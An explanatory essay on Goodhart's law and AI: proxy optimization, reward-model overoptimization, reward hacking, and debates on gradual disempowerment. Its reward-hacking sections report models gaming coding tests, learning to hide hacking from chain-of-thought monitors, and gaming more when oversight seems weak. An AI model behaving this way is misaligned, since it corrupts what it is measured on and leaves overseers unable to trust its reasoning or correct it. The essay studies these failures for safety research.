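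One proof shows that if people consider no situation perfect, a check that allows even one disagreement could pass a machine that ends up in the worst possible situation. For example, twenty on/off switches can be set in more than a million ways, and a wrong value for just one of those settings could be enough. The proof does not estimate how likely training is to produce such a machine.

### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

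Another way to model the problem is to treat each score as the true value plus an error. A very high score can then come from a very good answer or a very large error. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare in each. Human height has thin tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times as rich as average.

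In the table below, a developer generates a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first scorer's errors follow the same bell curve. The second scorer is identical except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault, which adds between a thousand and a million points to its score. This fault is a simple stand-in for a heavy tail of errors. Answers that trigger it are of average quality.

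| Answers generated | Average true quality of the winner, thin-tailed errors | Average true quality of the winner, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With thin-tailed errors, the winning answer's quality keeps improving as the developer generates more answers, though about half of its score is always error. With the faulty scorer, quality improves at first and then collapses. Among 10,000 answers, at least one has almost certainly triggered the fault, and the answer with the largest bonus wins, so the developer does no better than choosing at random. If faulty answers were also one point worse than average, the final figure would be −1.00 and the selection would do harm.

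With only ten answers, the two scorers give almost the same results, so a small trial would probably not reveal the fault. Chinese newspapers had a similar problem in 1958, when they celebrated the highest reported rice yields. False reports could exceed the limits on real yields by any amount, so the biggest exaggeration set the record.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues analysed this problem for language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from a flawed score. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can still reach an extremely high score without being any more useful than the original. If the errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty keeps making the model more useful. They also found errors consistent with thin tails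 in some existing scoring models, which is mildly reassuring.

A developer can also limit the search. Cross and colleagues cite Jessica Taylor's proposed "quantilizer", which chooses at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the highest. With the faulty scorer in the table, choosing at random from the top 1 per cent of a large number of answers gives an average quality of about 1.7, because only a tenth of that top 1 per cent is faulty. That is better than any result in the last column, but worse than a reliable scorer could achieve with 10,000 answers.

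### Measuring the rise and fall

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton were the first to measure this effect systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which predict human ratings and supply the score for training a chatbot. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. They then trained other reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies, and tracked the gold and proxy scores as they optimized a language model against a proxy.

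The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they used reinforcement learning, in which a model gradually shifts towards responses that score well, the change in the gold score followed this formula:

*Gain in gold score = d(a − b log d)*

Here *d* is the distance between the trained model's responses and the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *a* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly that help wears off.

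If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, for example, the gain is 1.00 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. It falls to 0.62 at a distance of 6 and to zero at 7.4. Under this formula, the gain always reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A better proxy can greatly extend the useful range. Halving *b* to 0.25 moves the peak to a distance of 20 and raises it to 5.0. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally held up better under optimization.

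They also generated many responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, as in the example of the two scorers. The gold score again rose and then fell, although a slightly different formula fitted it. Thin-tailed errors unrelated to quality would not normally cause a fall, so the fall suggests that some responses scored well on the proxy because of features that made them worse.

The experiment is limited because the gold model is itself a proxy. A fall in its score means that two programs disagree, and nobody measured whether people would have been worse off. The researchers could see the peak only because they had the gold score as an independent check.

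Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimization. They argue that a trained system will always differ from what its developers wanted, because developers cannot express their intentions exactly as a formula, and training with limited data and computing power never satisfies the formula perfectly.

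Gao and colleagues' results partly answer this, since their curves changed fairly predictably with the size of the reward model. But a developer could use such curves only where something like a gold score exists, and none exists for a community's well-being. Maier and colleagues also suggest that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization. But being unable to rule out severe failure does not make it the likely result, and the thin tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence against it.

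### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes from reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The tests are a proxy for whether the program works.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers another way to catch hacking. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, as it worked on coding tasks. This could detect hacking far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, which meant the monitor was no longer an independent check. Behaviour improved under light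 optimization, but under heavier optimization models learned to hide their intentions and went on hacking.

Something similar happened by accident at Google, as Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts was also affecting what a model wrote in its reasoning. A passage from Google's full safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results for a small training run that was not part of any production model:

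| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its solutions were getting worse. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the actual number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss hacking less often, but not that it caused the extra hacking. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

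Reward hacking can also depend on whether a model is likely to be caught. *why do models task game*, an investigation of several recent models, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, about how capable the grader was, and about whether partial success would earn points. A test with obvious supervision could therefore underestimate how often such a model games its tasks elsewhere, much as laboratory tests underestimated the emissions of Volkswagen's cars.

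These studies show that training can produce reward hacking and teach models to conceal it, but they do not measure harm to users. Hacks are also unusually easy to detect in coding, because researchers can inspect a program and see whether it works.

### What the models leave out

The stock of resources is fixed in the mathematical models, but optimization can also increase it. Suppose better technology raised the limit in the website example from 100 to 400. Maximizing the same proxy would then give 14.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality, for a total of 28.3. That is more than the previous best of 20, even with no diversity or well-being. Whether people would be better off depends on whether revenue can make up for a miserable community, as adding the four attributes together assumes.

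A more important omission is people's ability to notice a problem and change the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address this in the second half of their paper, where a person checks the machine at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the machine off. If the machine might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if it wastes nothing, the person can do better by building each new proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use.

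At the start of the website example, moving a little attention from diversity to revenue raises revenue by seven times as much as it lowers diversity. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right proxy at first. Their advantage shrinks as they grow, and disappears when all four attributes reach 5. A person who stopped the machine there would keep the full value of 20. Someone who checked late, when diversity and well-being had fallen to 1, could restore the site by making those two the new proxy. The machine can therefore do good if people change its proxy along the way, even though it does harm when the proxy is fixed.

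This works only if the machine changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks it, and doesn't stop the person from changing the proxy. In the model, every loss is also reversible. That can be true of lost variety in a website's content, but not of the deaths of villagers who starve while officials correct a quota.

Neth objects that choosing the right new proxy requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. He suggests instead stopping whenever things are getting worse overall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be difficult to determine, because harm may be delayed or have another cause. Researchers with millions of hospital records, for example, still disagree about whether Medicare's readmission penalties increased deaths.

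## Whether the historical record carries over to AI

In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for finding the best combination of quantities within given limits. It worked so well on planning problems that he later tried it on his own diet. He collected figures on foods, then told his wife to feed him whatever was in the computer's solution. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failures he settled for a common-sense diet.

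A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in 2019 that history gives little support to Christiano's fear of machines pursuing measurable goals. In the critic's account, people try a new tool on everything they can think of, notice where it fails, and stop using it there, which rarely does large-scale harm. For example, someone in 1950 might have feared that computers, which could only do arithmetic, would make people forget about love and justice. But people used computers for the problems they could solve and went on caring about the rest.

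Dantzig could notice the failure more easily than most people can, because the diet his program recommended included an absurd amount of vinegar and he would have had to drink it. Doctors who prescribed heart-rhythm drugs saw the extra heartbeats disappear, but only a randomised trial revealed that the drugs were causing deaths. Noticing a failure may not be enough to get it fixed. Wells Fargo had evidence of cheating for at least 14 years before it gave up its sales goals.

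Replies to the critic pointed out two ways in which AI might differ from earlier tools. First, Dantzig could ignore his algorithm's advice, but an AI system that acts for itself can do harm before anyone has looked at its plan. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot than the large amount of vinegar in Dantzig's diet. Second, Christiano's scenario assumes that AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent of it, and Clarke makes a similar assumption. No earlier technology has had such a role, so there is no close precedent.

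The point about advice is much stronger in late 2026 than it was in 2019, because AI agents now write and run software and finish long tasks without a person approving each step. People still do most paid work, own the companies and hold public office, so AI is far from running most of the economy, but that might change within years. To take invented figures, if AI did 2 per cent of the economy's work and its share doubled every year, it would pass 90 per cent in less than six years, which is less than half the time Wells Fargo needed to correct one bad measure. Nothing guarantees growth like that.

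The critic also asked why measurability should matter more than the other limits of machine learning, such as its need for huge amounts of data. One reply was that progress would probably remove the other limits, and that the effort most likely to fail was getting AI to do what people mean and not just what they measure. The reward hacking of 2025 and 2026 partly supports that reply, since some models still game their tests even though models have become far more capable.

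### Hanson's objection

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares Christiano's worry with economic research on principals and agents. A principal hires an agent to act for them, as shareholders hire a manager. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often keep extra benefits, which economists call agency rents.

Hanson thinks such losses probably grow in proportion to the work. If an agent produces 100 units and wastes or keeps 10, an agent who produces 200 might waste or keep 20, and the principal's share would still double from 90 to 180. The principal would be worse off with the better agent only if more than 110 of the 200 units were lost. Hanson knows of nothing in the research that supports losses this large. The models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses in them are still modest. He also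 doubts that a 12-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom would be worse off with cleverer ones.

Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents do betray their principals when institutions are too weak to stop them. Edward V of England, for example, became king at 12 in 1483, and within three months the uncle appointed to protect him had taken his place.

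Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. After an extensive search, they knew of only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out unpleasant surprises. Hanson answered that one can make this kind of complaint about any theory. He has a point, but a model that assumes there are no surprises is poor evidence that they won't happen. Carlier and Davidson also suggest that AI systems might earn only small rents, because developers can copy them cheaply and the copies would compete with each other.

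When asked, Christiano said his scenario does not require enormous agency rents. He thinks AI will probably make people richer in absolute terms, unless they end up in conflict with it. But he says people also care about "our fraction of influence over the future", and he worries that ordinary rents could gradually enrich AI systems until that fraction is small.

### Living worse and losing influence

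Christiano's answer separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that life gets worse year by year as proxies crowd out what people value, and that people live well but lose their influence over the future. Even sympathetic readers have disagreed about which he meant. One reader took the essay to describe people leading great lives with little control over what came next, but when he mentioned this to about six others interested in AI safety, none had read it that way.

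People could grow richer every year while their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while people's grows by 5 per cent. After about 99 years, AI systems would control half of the total, and people would be more than 120 times as rich as at the start.

Clarke describes four worlds that could result from Christiano's scenario. In the worst, people slowly die out. In the second, they are free of disease but spend their lives in addictive and unrewarding virtual realities. In the third, life is better than today, but human values are only one of many forces shaping the future. In the best, people correct the proxies along the way and lead fairly worthwhile lives, though they still use only part of what the universe has to offer. Clarke thinks Christiano had the third in mind, and says it isn't clear why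 that one is the most likely.

The seven historical cases are evidence against the claim that life generally gets worse, because several targets left people better off and the average effect of such schemes seems to be small. But the cases also include the Chinese famine, so they don't rule out disaster.

The historical cases provide almost no evidence on the claim about influence. No researcher in any of the cases measured who was steering society, and people ran the institutions throughout. A century of rising life expectancy is equally compatible with losing influence and keeping it. But the cases do help with one step in the argument about influence, which is whether people can change a harmful arrangement once they rely on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this part of its definition, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence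 and, for good, any realistic way of restoring it.

### Clarke's five mechanisms of lock-in

Christiano says little about why people could not take their influence back. Clarke describes five mechanisms that might prevent them from doing so, and finds historical precedents in climate change, the agricultural revolution and the colonization of New Zealand. The table pairs each mechanism with one of his precedents.

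| Mechanism | How it would work with AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A company that gives up AI loses business to those that keep it | Māori tribes that did not obtain guns suffered terribly in wars with those that did |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from AI lobby against limits on it | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 |
| Ambiguity | The official figures keep improving, so people cannot agree that anything is wrong | Trade with the British at first made Māori better off |
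| Dependency | People lose the skills to do the work themselves | Farming communities grew too large to return to hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | AI systems manipulate people or resist changes that would lower their scores | Once established, the British confiscated Māori land and went to war |

Clarke illustrates dependency with electricity. If researchers found that using it would make the future worse, people would be very unlikely to give it up. They would instead look for ways to modify the power network and try to discredit the research.

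Each of the three precedents differs from Christiano's scenario in an important way. Climate change is hard to reverse for physical reasons, as Clarke acknowledges, not because people have lost the power to act. Early farming may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, though researchers dispute some of the skeletal evidence. But the farmers' descendants eventually lived far longer than hunter-gatherers did.

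New Zealand is the closest historical parallel to people losing influence while getting richer. In 1769 Māori were the only people there. About 540 chiefs later signed the Māori version of a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers, and by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. But Māori lost their land to people who had their own aims and eventually an army, not because they pursued a bad measure. Their case is therefore more like the influence-seeking AI in Part II of Christiano's essay than the failing proxies in Part I.

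Clarke also chose cases in which lock-in happened, and he recommends looking for cases in which it did not. Several of the seven cases are of this second kind. Wells Fargo faced competition and its executives benefited from the sales goals, but the bank still dropped the goals. Congress replaced the school accountability law, and China's government cut its share of the harvest. Competition and self-interest delayed these corrections but did not prevent them. None of the cases properly tests dependency, because a bank can still open accounts without sales goals, and a school can teach without the threat of closure.

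Clarke also expects AI to differ most from earlier technologies in the dependency it creates. Those technologies made some skills obsolete, but production still needed people at most stages. If AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, societies may close most of the schools that train them. He also expects misinformation to make ambiguity worse. He is less sure about speed. If harm develops slowly, people may ignore the warnings, as they did with climate change. They are more likely to recognize the danger if it develops quickly, but they will have less time to act.

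### Whether AI is harder to inspect than people

Another of Clarke's reasons for pessimism is that machine learning systems are harder to understand than human institutions. People can usually see into institutions well enough to catch those who tamper with the figures, as they eventually did with CompStat. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning systems are much easier to inspect than human beings, since nobody can examine every connection in a police officer's brain. So replacing officers one at a time should not make tampering harder to catch, but replacing a whole department with a single system might, because a department has files, meetings and colleagues who can be questioned.

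Another commenter objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's software showed someone a particular post. Shah expected that AI systems would probably communicate in ordinary language and work in separate parts, much as people do. Clarke partly agreed but thought competition might push companies towards arrangements that suit machines and people can't follow.

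Shah's 2020 prediction about language has held up well. Many current models reason in words developers can read. But the experiments at OpenAI and Google suggest that AI systems will stay easier to inspect than people only as long as developers avoid rewarding them for looking good under inspection.

Shah also questioned one of Clarke's examples, police software that is biased against black people but that departments keep because it is cheap. Shah argued that without the software there might be more crime, higher costs and officers with biases of their own, and that it isn't obvious people would prefer this on reflection. Clarke agreed, but added that using such software now could make it harder to abandon later, when AI is more powerful.

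### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the claim about influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little reason to listen to its citizens. It could also use AI to influence their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

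The Chinese famine suggests that being needed protects people less than this argument implies. The state depended completely on peasants for food, yet millions of them starved. People can also be protected without being needed. Retired people in rich democracies produce little, and governments still pay their pensions. But pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well if hardly anyone worked.

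*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed criticism. It grants that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own companies, land and shares, and that AI could invest for them. Governments could also tax AI and share the money out. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The essay considers it more likely that a small group ends up with nearly all the power. It estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, in a world where AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

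Kulveit replied that property and taxes are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and that formal authority can remain after real power is gone. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and James II was deposed. The monarchy's history therefore shows that an office can outlast its power, but not that power is usually lost unnoticed.

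In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a related objection. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would limit the harm, as people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. The seven cases support him up to a point. Families campaigned over Stafford Hospital, and bank staff wrote to their chief executive. But these efforts took years to succeed, and Chinese officials who saw Peng Dehuai purged learned to keep quiet. Jedlička also expects that conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions, so he does not find resistance entirely reassuring.

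People might start to lose some influence well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. Such a team may win business by producing work more cheaply, even if the work reflects its members' values less well. This is another case of the multitask problem, in which the unmeasured task is reflecting those values.

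### Checks, corrections and complaints

The seven cases suggest that targets do less harm when outsiders can check the outcome, when people can change the rules quickly, and when the people harmed can complain or leave. AI seems likely to improve some of these conditions and weaken others.

AI should make independent checks much cheaper. For example, software could compare every call to the police with the crime records, whereas inspectors in England and Wales checked only a sample. A health service could use AI to contact everyone who left a waiting list and ask whether they still needed treatment.

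A checker may share the faults of what it checks. Suppose an AI system misses 10 of every 100 false records. A second system with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would miss only about one of those ten, while a copy of the first system would miss them all. Companies that build their products on the same few models could easily end up using a copy as the checker.

Software can be corrected far more quickly than people can, as OpenAI's flattering chatbot was. But a fault can spread as fast as its fix, and speed helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. Speed also helps less if companies depend so heavily on a system that they can't switch it off.

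AI probably weakens people's ability to complain most of all. In several of the cases, police officers, nurses or bank staff helped expose the truth about their own organisations. If AI systems did those jobs, there might be nobody with both the knowledge and the motive to speak up. Developers could train AI to report wrongdoing, and its logs would be more complete than a nurse's memory, but the organisation under suspicion might control both the training and the logs.

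AI may make it easier for customers to complain and leave. An AI assistant could read a bank's terms, notice an account that the customer never opened, write the complaint and move the money elsewhere. This would have helped many of Wells Fargo's customers. It would do less for a student who stays on TikTok because everyone else is there, or for a country that fears falling behind its rivals.

### What AI could do better than a quota

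Many targets in the seven cases failed because the people who set them could afford to measure only a small part of what they wanted. AI could let them measure more. School test scores, for instance, become inflated when teachers can predict the questions. A program that writes and marks new questions could test different skills every time, so teachers would have no reason to neglect any of them. AI can also read patients' comments about their care, which waiting-time figures leave out.

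An AI system may also follow the purpose of an instruction even when no quota can fully express it. Dantzig's computer produced a diet that included gallons of vinegar because nothing in his figures ruled it out. A current chatbot can take into account that people don't drink vinegar by the gallon without being told. A hospital manager could ask such a system to shorten waits without delaying follow-up appointments, and it would interpret the request to mean that patients' sight matters more than the target.

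However, a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Models that game coding tests often understand what the programmer wanted, and sometimes state it in their written reasoning. Training a system on approval also gives it an incentive to tell the manager that follow-up appointments are going well, even if they aren't. The advantage over a quota is therefore real when people can check the result, but uncertain otherwise.

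In the comments on *What failure looks like*, one reader expected people to solve the problem of failing proxies by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. The researcher Carl Shulman thought the halfway world of Part I would not last. He expected people with fairly well-behaved AI to use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo things like feeds that maximise clicks, while people who could no longer undo them would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano himself wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.
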